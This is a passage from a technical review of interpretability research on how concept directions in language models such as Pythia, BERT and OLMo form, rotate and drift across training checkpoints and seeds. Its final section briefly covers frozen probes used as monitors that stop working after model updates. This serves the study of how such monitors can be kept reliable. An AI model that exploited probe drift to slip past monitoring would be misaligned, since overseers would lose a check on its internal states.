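Averaging the timing of a change across layers can give a training step at which little happens. In Pythia-1B, Wang and colleagues measured how well a linear probe recovers a token's overall frequency. Probe performance rose most steeply between steps 32 and 64 in five of the 14 layers with usable data, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The average timing for the whole model falls between those two periods.

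### A truth direction that appears abruptly in a small model

The clearest example of a concept direction appearing suddenly comes from a toy experiment. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues ask why a model that only predicts the next token would separate true statements from false ones. They propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so recognising a falsehood helps the model predict what follows. They found some support for this in 2,913 annotated news articles. Among the events whose status the annotators were certain about, about 2% had not happened, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

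Their toy data isolate this effect. Each training sequence has the form

x y x′ y′

where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in the sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices whether y is correct for x can therefore predict y′ better. With very many attributes, the gain is

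H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per sequence. This is one bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a one-layer transformer with fixed, mutually perpendicular token vectors and attention that averages equally over the tokens so far. After training, each subject contributes the negative of its own vector and a vector that predicts its correct attribute. Each attribute contributes its subject's vector and the negative of the vector that predicts it. These contributions cancel when "Paris" follows "France". When "Rome" follows "France", they leave four perpendicular vectors, one each for France, Paris, Italy and Rome.

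At this point a linear probe still cannot separate true from false. Its score is one number for the subject plus one for the attribute, so the scores of France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as those of France–Rome and Italy–Paris. The two true pairs therefore can't both score above a threshold while the two false pairs score below it.

Layer normalisation, which here rescales every activation to the same length, makes the separation possible. Suppose each of the four leftover vectors has length 1 before averaging. The activation at the attribute also contains the attribute's own vector and a position vector, both of length 1. After a true pair, only these two remain, so the activation has length √2. After a false pair, the leftover vectors raise its length to √3. Normalisation divides by the length, so the component along the position vector becomes 0.71 for true pairs and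 0.58 for false ones, and a threshold of 0.64 separates them. Because the activation is shorter after a true pair, normalisation also produces larger scores, which makes the model more confident in its next answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a less restricted version, in which the token vectors and attention could also change. It used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 256-dimensional activations, and 99% of the training sequences were true. Within 1,000 batches, the model gave the correct attribute on over 99% of true sequences, and it also gave the correct attribute with near certainty after false ones. A linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly much later, after about 7,500 batches of 128 sequences. By then the model had trained on roughly a million sequences, about 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, it began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after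 a false pair. A probe still did no better than always guessing the more common class when applied to activations before normalisation, and succeeded only on those after it.

This result meets most of the conditions for a sudden change. The curves average five seeds, and nothing in the training data changes at batch 7,500. However, the truth probe's AUROC can rise faster than the encoding. In the idealised model, the classes become separable as soon as the contributions begin to cancel, even if the gap between them is tiny. A steadily growing gap could therefore make the AUROC jump from chance to near 1 once it exceeds the remaining noise. The change in the model's own predictions is better evidence that something important happens at this point, although a plot of the gap would show whether the encoding itself changes suddenly.

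The timing also depends on the data. The encoding appears later when a larger share of the sequences are true. It still appears when 99.9% are true, but it is absent from the fully trained model when all of them are. Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the delay exactly. They refitted the probe throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the direction rotates after the encoding appears.

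### The same test in Pythia

The two phases also appear when small transformers with more standard layers learn real facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models of several depths on pairs of sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false. The models memorised the facts quickly and encoded truth later.

The sequence is less orderly in a model pretrained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B series of four factual statements in which the statements before the last were either all true or all false. They trained a probe to distinguish true contexts from false ones and measured how often the model completed the final statement correctly. The last column of the table shows how much the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, increases when the context is false.

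| Step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of truth probe | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 130,000 | 86% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

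Truth becomes readable over tens of thousands of steps, while the model is still memorising facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that these phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. The average across facts could rise smoothly even if each fact, or each type of fact, changed abruptly at a different time. The table doesn't show whether this happened or whether every fact was learned gradually.

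The AUROCs are also noisy. The untrained model should score about 0.5 but scores 0.38, and the AUROC falls by 0.05 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering. Because of this noise, an automatic search for the steepest rise per log step across all 15 checkpoints would select the recovery between steps 130,000 and 143,000, long after truth had become readable. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by using checkpoints that are roughly evenly spaced on a log scale.

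The mechanism may differ as well. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their broader hypothesis, that the model uses a truth signal from the context, has more support in Llama-3-8B. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. Steering along the difference of means at layer 11 tended to raise its probability again. These tests provide little evidence about how suddenly the model learned to use the signal.

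### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Probes require a researcher to choose the concept in advance. A crosscoder instead finds features in the activations of several checkpoints at once. It gives each feature a strength on every token, written f, and keeps those strengths the same for all checkpoints. Each checkpoint c has its own matrix D_c, with one direction per feature, and its own constant vector b_c. The crosscoder approximates that checkpoint's activation as

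h_c ≈ D_c f + b_c

Training penalises the crosscoder for reconstruction errors, the use of many features at once, and long feature vectors. A feature's vector therefore shrinks almost to zero at any checkpoint where the feature is useless. A feature that persists has a vector of substantial length at every checkpoint, and the angle between those vectors measures how far its direction has turned.

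*Crosscoding Through Time* uses this method on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and usually compares three checkpoints. The task is subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject.

A feature can be present without affecting the answer, so the study also estimates what happens when a feature's strength goes to zero. Its indirect effect at checkpoint c, IE_c, is the resulting increase in the log-probability of the wrong word relative to the correct one. The relative indirect effect is

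|IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

A feature with effects of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.03 at three checkpoints has relative effects of 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15, so the model uses it mainly at the middle checkpoint. Relative effects are calculated from absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and harms at another can appear equally important at both. The table gives examples from Pythia-1B.

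| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features often respond to particular words or fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. In BLOOM, features for single languages are similarly replaced by ones that several languages share, especially languages in the Latin script. The set of important features continues to change after accuracy has levelled off. Pythia's agreement accuracy hardly changes between 4 and 286 billion tokens, yet many of the 100 most influential features matter mainly at one of those two checkpoints.

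This turnover could change a concept direction even if the surviving features don't move. For example, if a probe for plural subjects reads a sum of several features and training replaces half of them, the probe's direction changes. But three checkpoints are too few to tell whether the replacement was sudden. The study also chose its checkpoints partly because accuracy or activations shifted there, and its limitations section notes that this choice can influence the conclusions.

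### Do features rotate after they appear?

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, again at a middle layer. They used all 20 available checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Some features exist from the start, weaken suddenly around step 128, recover and then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form at about step 1,000. Some of these reach full strength abruptly and others gradually.

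For features of this later kind in Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues compared the directions at every pair of checkpoints. Directions from before step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular to those from after it. The directions keep rotating after that, but more gradually on average, and at the end of training they still have a notable cosine similarity to those from just after step 1,000.

The turn at step 1,000 is less convincing as a rotation. These features only begin to form at that point, so their earlier direction vectors are very short and may be mostly noise. Noise would be nearly perpendicular to the later directions, so most of the features may have had no earlier direction to turn from. Comparing only features that are already strong at step 512 would be a better test of sudden rotation.

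The gradual drift afterwards is an average over thousands of features, so it could hide sudden jumps in individual ones. If every feature turned by 60° in a single jump, each at a random time, the average cosine with the starting directions would still fall smoothly from 1 to 0.5. Only the curves of individual features can show whether each one drifts or jumps.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, do follow individual features as they form, mainly in Pythia-410M. They trained a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, starting each one from the dictionary for the previous checkpoint so that feature numbers would keep their meaning. For each feature, they took the text positions that activate it most strongly at the end of training. They then measured, at every checkpoint,

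M = average cosine among those activations − average cosine among random activations

M rises smoothly for most features. Features for single tokens are well formed almost from the beginning, while those for broader concepts take longer.

Xu and colleagues also found that directions continue to drift after a feature has taken on a recognisable meaning, and settle only late in training. This agrees with the slow rotation that Ge and colleagues found using a crosscoder. Xu and colleagues start each dictionary from the previous one, which could make directions appear to change more smoothly than they do, but a further check suggests that this does not create the convergence they report. Both studies use Pythia, so their agreement is better evidence that the result holds across methods than across models.

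### Syntax in BERT and induction heads

Interest in sudden changes goes back to studies of particular mechanisms, such as induction heads. These attention heads help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier and "Harry" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form within a short window early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next.

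Chen and colleagues trained BERT models with three seeds and tracked how accurately the attention heads link words that depend on each other grammatically, such as a verb and its object. This accuracy spikes during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models start to score grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones in difficult test pairs. The two changes occur in the same order in all three runs, and the public MultiBERTs follow similar curves.

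The transition also holds up against the objection about thresholds that Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2023 against many reports of sudden new abilities. Chen and colleagues still found it when they used continuous measures, and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of training steps. They then changed the training objective to discourage heads from attending to grammatically related words. When they kept this change throughout training, neither break clearly appeared and the models did not acquire the more complex grammar.

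BERT's acquisition of syntax is the best-supported sudden transition in this literature, but Chen and colleagues measured attention patterns and behaviour, not concept directions. Attention heads can start to attend to different words without changing the direction that represents, say, plural subjects. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did measure angles between probe subspaces across BERT checkpoints, but no published study appears to have compared such angles with the two sudden changes Chen and colleagues found in the same training run.

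For induction heads, the nearest evidence comes from the crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appear mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The features related to induction therefore don't all appear together, even if the heads form quickly. Ge and colleagues report when these features appear, but don't separately report how far their directions, or those of unrelated concepts, turn while the heads form.

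A sudden change in behaviour can also come well after the change inside the model. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and subtracted the score on a control task with random word labels. This adjusted score rose fastest at about step 297, while the model's own agreement accuracy rose fastest at about step 1,414. Each checkpoint has roughly double the step number of the last, so the gap is about two checkpoints. Looking for rotation only around the jump in behaviour could therefore miss the period when the direction was forming.

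Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations falls within a concept's subspace. They compared this share with the share in a random subspace of the same size, again subtracting the result for random labels. In Pythia-410M, the measure first peaks before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of 12 concepts. That count falls to eight using the highest peak instead of the first, and to four using the point where half the total has accumulated. About 45% of the single-layer curves have more than one peak, and some peaks come after decodability has levelled off. Training therefore continues to act on these subspaces, which is consistent with the slow drift of features but doesn't prove that the subspaces rotate.

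### Checkpoint spacing, thresholds and changes in the training recipe

Uneven checkpoint spacing can't by itself explain the contrast at step 1,000 in Pythia. Steps 512 and 2,000 are only two doublings apart, while steps 2,000 and 143,000 are six doublings apart. If directions turned at a constant rate, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, they would change more over the longer interval. In the crosscoder results, they change more over the shorter one. Spacing does limit how sudden we can show the change to be, because Pythia has only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000. The block boundaries in Olmo 3 are harder to interpret because some of its checkpoints are 100,000 steps apart.

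Threshold measures plausibly explain some jumps in accuracy, but not a jump in the angle between two directions. That angle can still jump if the extraction procedure switches to a different direction, as may have happened with the principal components in CrystalCoder.

Changes in the learning rate are a more serious concern for Pythia. Its learning rate rises for the first 1% of training, until about step 1,430, and then declines. The turning point at step 1,000 falls near the peak, when each update moves the weights furthest. Li and colleagues also place a broad collapse and recovery of activation geometry around this warm-up. But Ge and colleagues found that, at about the same time, the model's predictions come close to the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. They argue that the model must then form more specific features to reduce the loss further, which would produce a turning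 point even at a constant learning rate.

Finding the same timing in both Pythia sizes does little to distinguish between these explanations, because all Pythia models use the same data order and relative warm-up. Chen and colleagues' BERT runs are better evidence that the learning-rate schedule alone doesn't determine when a transition happens. In those runs, warm-up ends at step 10,000, well before syntax appears. When they suppressed the syntactic attention pattern but kept the same schedule, a different break appeared in the loss at about step 6,000.

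Pythia draws on one data mix throughout, so changes in the data are easier to rule out as an explanation. They could still be the explanation in runs with planned stages, such as CrystalCoder's. In Olmo 3, the large turn at supervised fine-tuning happens when both the data and the training procedure change, so it is not evidence that directions reorganise spontaneously.

An experiment could separate the causes with a modest amount of compute, because the early part of a run is short. A researcher could train several seeds of a small Pythia model to step 4,000, save a checkpoint every 50 steps, and measure the angle of a few concept directions on fixed prompts, with a split-half noise ceiling at each checkpoint. Repeating the runs with a warm-up twice as long would show whether the turn moves with the learning rate or stays at the point where the model has learned the common word pairs.

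## Are directions more alike across checkpoints of one run than across runs?

Most directions keep turning slowly after they form. Models trained separately with the same architecture and recipe but different random seeds provide a baseline for this drift. In BERT, the subspaces that probes find for a task are nearly perpendicular across seeds but much closer across neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Different seeds may still represent the task in the same way, because two models can compute exactly the same function in different coordinates. In that case, the plain angle between their directions mostly reflects the choice of coordinates.

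### Nine tasks in five BERT runs

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the principal angles described earlier. They started from the official MultiBERTs checkpoints for five seeds, which cover 2 million training steps but include none between step 0 and step 20,000. Many probes were already close to their final scores by step 20,000, so the team retrained the first stretch from each seed's initial weights and saved 29 early checkpoints per seed. Together with the official checkpoints, this gave them 290 models. They trained one probe per model for each of nine tasks, or 2,610 probes in total.

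Every probe classifies individual tokens. For a task such as sentiment, each token in a review carries the label of the whole review. Besides the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, they measured the codelength

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y | x)] + KL(β‖γ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who has the probe's predictions. The second is the length of the probe's description, measured by how far the distribution β of its weights departs from a prior γ that favours weights near zero. Codelength is a useful addition because probes on untrained models already reach an F1 above 60% for parts of speech and coreference, probably by memorising the fixed vector of each token. Each codelength is therefore reported as a share of the untrained model's.

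| Task | Classes | How the F1 score develops |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 51 | Above 90% of its final value within about 10,000 steps |
| Topic of an email | 20 | The same |
| Semantic tags | 69 | Similar, but more variable |
| Syntactic dependencies | 36 | Most gains between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then a slow rise until about 100,000 |
| Coreference | 2 | The same |
| Named entities | 18 entity types | Slow rise that continues after step 100,000 |
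| Sentiment | 2 | Early growth, then a small boost after step 100,000 |
| Inference between two sentences | 3 | The same |
| Question answering | 2 | Some improvement after step 100,000, but mostly near the 50% baseline |

The steepest learning ends after about 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of training. Closed categories, such as pronouns and numbers, stabilise early, and later gains come largely from open-ended ones, such as the names of people and organisations. The codelength for parts of speech keeps falling after F1 levels off, so the information continues to become easier to extract.

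### Angles within a run and between runs

Within one run, the task subspaces turn a great deal between neighbouring checkpoints in the first 100 steps, and less from then until about step 1,000. They turn by around 45° per checkpoint during the steep learning phase, and by between 5° and 20° by the end of training.

The angles between the subspaces of models with different seeds, compared at the same step, are consistently above 80°. The runs that repeated early training used a slightly different corpus because the original text isn't public. When an original and a repeated run started from the same weights, their subspaces ended up about 60° apart. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the initial weights affect the subspaces more than minor differences in the data do.

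Differences in which layers the probes read are unlikely to explain the angles above 80° between seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues summarise each probe's mix of layers by its average depth. This depth shifts during training, with sentiment and inference, for example, moving towards higher layers and topic towards lower ones. But it varies little between seeds, as do the probes' scores, so the models seem to store the same information at similar depths.

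The angles within a run compare neighbouring checkpoints, so they do not show that distant checkpoints are also alike, because small turns can add up. If a direction turned by 45° in each of the nine 1,000-step intervals between steps 1,000 and 10,000, every time towards a new dimension, the cosine between the first and last directions would be 0.71⁹, or about 0.04. The two directions would then be 87° apart, roughly as far apart as directions from runs with different seeds.

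If most of the 45° came from noise in the individual probes, however, it would not accumulate, and the angle over the whole period would also be about 45°. The 60° result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the directions in two runs with the same initial weights and similar text might turn a long way along nearly the same path. Comparing each checkpoint with the final one, as well as with its neighbour, would show how much of the turning accumulates.

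### What angle would chance produce?

Chance angles shrink as the number of classes grows, so an angle of 80° means something different for 2 classes than for 69. For two random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, the largest cosine is about

2√k / √d

when k is large but still much smaller than d. The average cosine over all k principal angles is lower, at about 0.85√k / √d. The activations of these BERT models have 768 dimensions, which gives the following chance levels if each class adds one dimension. The formula for the largest cosine is too high for very small k, so the row for sentiment uses a direct calculation.

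| Task | Dimensions | Smallest angle expected by chance | Average angle expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 86° | 88° |
| Topic | 20 | 71° | 82° |
| Parts of speech | 51 | 59° | 77° |
| Semantic tags | 69 | 53° | 75° |

The BERT study reports one angle per comparison, although each pair of subspaces has several. This angle is presumably an average, since the smallest angle between unrelated subspaces for parts of speech would be only about 59°. If it is an average, the angles above 80° across seeds are roughly what unrelated subspaces would produce, while 60° is clearly below chance for every task. If it were the smallest angle, 60° would not be evidence of similarity for parts of speech or semantic tags.

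In larger models, chance angles are closer to 90°. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured an average of 88.7° between random low-dimensional subspaces in a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions, the same value the formula gives for three-dimensional subspaces. A significance test depends on the spread of chance angles as well as their average. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* draws 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same dimensions as the real ones and uses the fifth percentile of their smallest angles as the cutoff. Neither baseline accounts for how unevenly real activations are distributed, so probes trained on random labels in both models would be a stricter control.

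### Why separate runs don't share coordinates

Consider a simplified transformer block that computes F(h) = W_out σ(W_in h), where σ is a non-linear function. Now rotate every activation with an orthogonal matrix Q, so that h becomes Qh, and adjust the weights to compensate:

W_in → W_in Qᵀ

W_out → Q W_out

Since QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the new block computes

Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q h) = Q F(h)

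The block adds its output to the residual stream, which becomes Qh + QF(h) = Q(h + F(h)), the original result rotated by Q. If we also rotate the token embeddings and undo the rotation where the model computes its word scores, the model's output stays exactly the same. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers for large models, emphasises that this works only if every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream uses the same rotation.

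The argument can still hold with normalisation. RMSNorm, a common type, divides each activation by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this result to rotate trained models, removing outlier dimensions before storing the numbers at lower precision.

A concept direction v in the original model becomes Qv in the rotated one. If Q is a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the cosine between v and Qv has a standard deviation of 0.036, so the angle between them will nearly always be between 84° and 96°. A probe from the first model will usually work poorly on the second, even though the two models give identical answers to every prompt and represent the concept identically apart from the rotation.

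Developers usually draw the initial weights from a distribution with no preferred direction, so a rotated version of a set of initial weights is as likely as the original. Two runs with different seeds can therefore learn the same features in unrelated coordinates.

Checkpoints of one run inherit their coordinates from the same initial weights. Training also puts little pressure on the whole space to rotate, because a shared rotation leaves the loss on every batch unchanged and the gradient therefore has no component along it. Individual directions can still turn as the model learns. A plain cosine between two checkpoints of a run can help measure that change, but it is not informative in this way between seeds, which don't share initial weights.

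### How normalisation and the optimiser limit the symmetry

Real transformers depend partly on the choice of coordinates because, after normalising, they usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so the gains no longer apply to the right quantities. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that if the gains stay where they are and differ from one another, the only exact symmetries left are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.

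LayerNorm, which both BERT and Pythia use, is more restrictive. It first subtracts the average over all coordinates, which singles out the direction in which every coordinate is equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. With the gains in place, the only transformations LayerNorm still allows are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together.

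For a finished model, these limits mostly come from how the weights are written. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the mean subtraction and the gains into neighbouring weight matrices, after which any rotation is allowed. This requires a network that normalises before each block, as Pythia does. BERT normalises after adding each block's output, so its gains act on the residual stream itself, and the rotation symmetry is at best approximate once those gains differ from one another.

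The optimiser matters more because it affects which solution training finds. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) notes that if two networks differ only by a rotation and train on the same data in the same order, they stay equivalent under plain gradient descent but not under Adam.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured this effect in a small matrix-fitting problem. A general rotation of the coordinates changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, while reordering coordinates and flipping signs changed nothing beyond rounding error. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating the weight space made Adam train a transformer less well but hardly affected a ResNet, an image model.

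Even so, Adam treats all coordinates alike. If it causes a feature to line up with a single coordinate, that could be coordinate 12 in one run and coordinate 400 in another, and the plain cosine between the two directions would still be near zero.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how much meaning individual coordinates have. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models. They used some of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations, which would make no difference to the correlations if coordinates were arbitrary.

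Across pairs of models that included Pythia-160M, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs. Two Pythia-160M models with different seeds had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs. Individual coordinates therefore have some meaning that recurs across models, but far too little to compare directions from different seeds without first aligning the models.

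### Fitting a map between seeds

To find out whether two seeds represent a concept differently, a researcher first has to align their activations, for example with an orthogonal map fitted on general text. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried this on nine seeds of Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary of directions. An autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than always predicting the average activation would. After McCann applied one orthogonal map, fitted on a single batch of activations, the reconstructions were almost as good as those of an autoencoder trained on the second seed, with the share of variance explained within 0.025 at every internal site.

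The fitted maps also resemble random rotations, with distances from the identity matrix within 0.1% of the value expected for a random rotation. This is roughly what we would expect from the symmetry argument for runs with independent initial weights.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this account. He found that the dictionaries' output directions match across seeds without any rotation, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. These directions lie in the same 512-dimensional space as the activations. If one seed's activations were a randomly rotated version of the other's, a direction's best match among several thousand unrelated ones should have a cosine below 0.2. The dictionaries may have started from the same random values and changed little in training, which would explain the high cosines but mean that they are not evidence about Pythia. McCann also reports that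 difference-of-means steering vectors consistently have the reverse effect when moved between Pythia seeds, whereas a random rotation should make the effect weak and its sign unpredictable.

The improvement in reconstruction is better evidence for shared structure, but it doesn't guarantee that every probe will transfer. A few axes can account for most of the variance explained, while a concept such as truth may lie along axes that account for little of it. A more relevant test would apply the map to a truth or harmfulness probe from one seed and compare the result with a probe refitted on the other seed.

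McCann reports that rotation also explains differences between checkpoints of one run, but this rotation could be smaller than the rotation between seeds. Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder on Pythia-160M and found that features at the end of training still have a notable cosine similarity with their directions from just after step 1,000. A random rotation in between would have removed that similarity.

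### Fifty Pythia runs

The BERT study used a model that fills in masked words, and its angles may not carry over to models that generate text. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also studied larger generative models, but task performance had already converged at the earliest available checkpoints. PolyPythias provided early checkpoints for ten seeds at each of five sizes, which made a closer test possible. Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same probing method to seven of the nine tasks, leaving out question answering and inference.

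The angle between consecutive checkpoints rises until about step 1,000, stays high until about step 10,000, and then falls to around 20° at the end of training. The curves are very similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.94. This replicates the BERT result for drift within a run, but not the comparison between seeds, because the angles are between checkpoints of the same run. When van der Wal and colleagues describe representations as stable across seeds, they mean that scores and rates of change follow similar curves, which can happen even if the coordinates are completely different.

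In both BERT and Pythia, learning is fastest between roughly steps 1,000 and 10,000, even though 10,000 steps correspond to about 133 million tokens in BERT and about 20 billion in Pythia. The phases therefore line up by the number of updates, not the amount of text. The learning rate can explain only part of the turning. In Pythia, the angles peak near the end of warm-up and roughly follow the learning rate afterward, but in BERT they were sometimes larger when the learning rate was low.

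Models trained from different seeds differ in behaviour as well as in coordinates. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. From about step 10,000 onward, models of the same size with different seeds have a kappa of about 0.5. A model's agreement with its own final answers is similar at that point but keeps rising until the end of training. Checkpoints of one run therefore become more alike in behaviour than separate runs are. A rotation wouldn't change any answers, so it can't explain this, and even the best map between two seeds may leave real differences.

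In two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, the loss spiked during training and final accuracy fell well below that of the other eight seeds. To find out when these two runs diverged, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, based on properties of the weights such as their size and variance. The other runs pass through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one. They deviated from the usual order long before their scores dropped.

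During this detour, the spread of the weight matrices' singular values first grew and then abruptly shrank, a sign that the weights changed in structure as well as size. Concept directions could well have turned unusually far then, but the published angles are averages over all seeds and would not show it. The typical 20° may therefore not apply to an unstable run, which matters to anyone relying on a frozen probe. The method can't yet serve as an early warning, because predicting a run's final accuracy from its states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

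### Two branches from one checkpoint

Two branches that continue training from the same checkpoint are an intermediate case between two checkpoints of one run and two separate runs. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied such branches in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They continued training the released OLMo-2 1B model for 2,000 steps and split the run at several points. The branches in each pair differed only in either the data they received or a tiny random change to one branch's starting weights. The table shows how far they had separated after 200 steps in an experiment that used the optimiser Muon for the large weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining weights.

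| Split at step | Difference between the branches | Distance between the weights, relative to their size | Positions where the most likely next token differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Data | 0.62% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | Data | 0.34% | 8.7% |
| 2,000 | Data | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | Weights, by one part in a million | 0.01% | 1.6% |

When the branches train on different data, their updates soon become nearly unrelated. The relative distance between the updates is about 1.39, close to the √2 expected for two unrelated vectors of equal length. But each update is tiny, so the branches' weights stay close together.

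The distance between the weights limits how far the shared coordinates can have turned, although Liu and colleagues didn't measure concept directions. Rotating the whole residual stream by an angle θ would change the weights by about 2 sin(θ/2) relative to their size, so a distance of 0.34% would correspond to a turn of only 0.2°. Unrelated runs would be around 141% apart. If the entire difference came from a rotation in one plane of the 2,048-dimensional space, and the weights were spread evenly over the dimensions, the turn could reach about 6°. The cosine between concept directions from two such branches should therefore be meaningful without aligning their coordinates first. Individual directions could still turn further through changes that aren't rotations, especially if the gap between the two class means is small.

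Branches can separate much more when they split early in training. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 77 million parameters from scratch for 5,000 steps. Changing its weights by one part in 100,000 at step 2,000 led to a relative distance of 0.39 to 0.40 between branches after another 1,000 steps. The branches disagreed on the most likely token at about 27% of positions, although their average losses were nearly equal. The same change at step 4,000 led to a distance below 0.015 and disagreement at no more than 1.5% of positions.

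Much of this contrast may reflect the learning rate, which was higher at step 2,000. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a 0.98 correlation with how far the branches' updates had separated. Even a distance of 0.40 would be a turn of only about 23° if it were all one shared rotation, so these branches probably still share most of their coordinates. The BERT models that shared only their initial weights had more time at high learning rates to separate, which may be why their angle of 60° lies between those of neighbouring checkpoints and those of different seeds.

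## When continued training hurts performance, is the concept lost or only moved?

A model that does worse on an old task after further training may have lost the information it needs, or may still have it in a form that its old readout cannot use. In experiments that distinguish these cases, performance often collapses long before the information is lost. Most of these experiments refit a readout to the changed model, which can make the loss of information look smaller than it is.

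### Two kinds of forgetting

Let F_A and F_B be the accuracy of the original readout at checkpoints A and B, and R_A and R_B the accuracy of a readout refitted at each one. Then

performance forgetting = F_A − F_B

representation forgetting = R_A − R_B

mismatch = (F_A − F_B) − (R_A − R_B)

The original readout can be the model's own output layer or a frozen probe. If the probe was fitted at A, F_A and R_A are equal, so the mismatch is R_B − F_B, the accuracy gained by refitting the probe at B.

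For the binding probes from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning run, performance forgetting is 0.864 − 0.714 = 0.150 and representation forgetting is 0.864 − 0.792 = 0.072, which leaves a mismatch of 0.078.

Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this split does not cleanly separate lost information from rotation, because the mismatch includes every change that refitting can undo. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. A linear map plus a constant, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases, but a rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift. The same paper describes a different failure in which freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, so the information had been lost.

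A monitor can also fail when both kinds of forgetting are close to zero. In the model updates that Shire and Kim studied, refitting changed the AUROC by a median of at most 0.01, yet the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. Most of the improvement from restandardising the activations came from re-estimating their mean, which suggests that they had mainly shifted. When the frozen probe does lose AUROC, refitting usually restores it. Shire and Kim cite Duan's finding that a retrained probe recovers a median of 98% of the loss across 42 comparisons.

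### The distinction in image models

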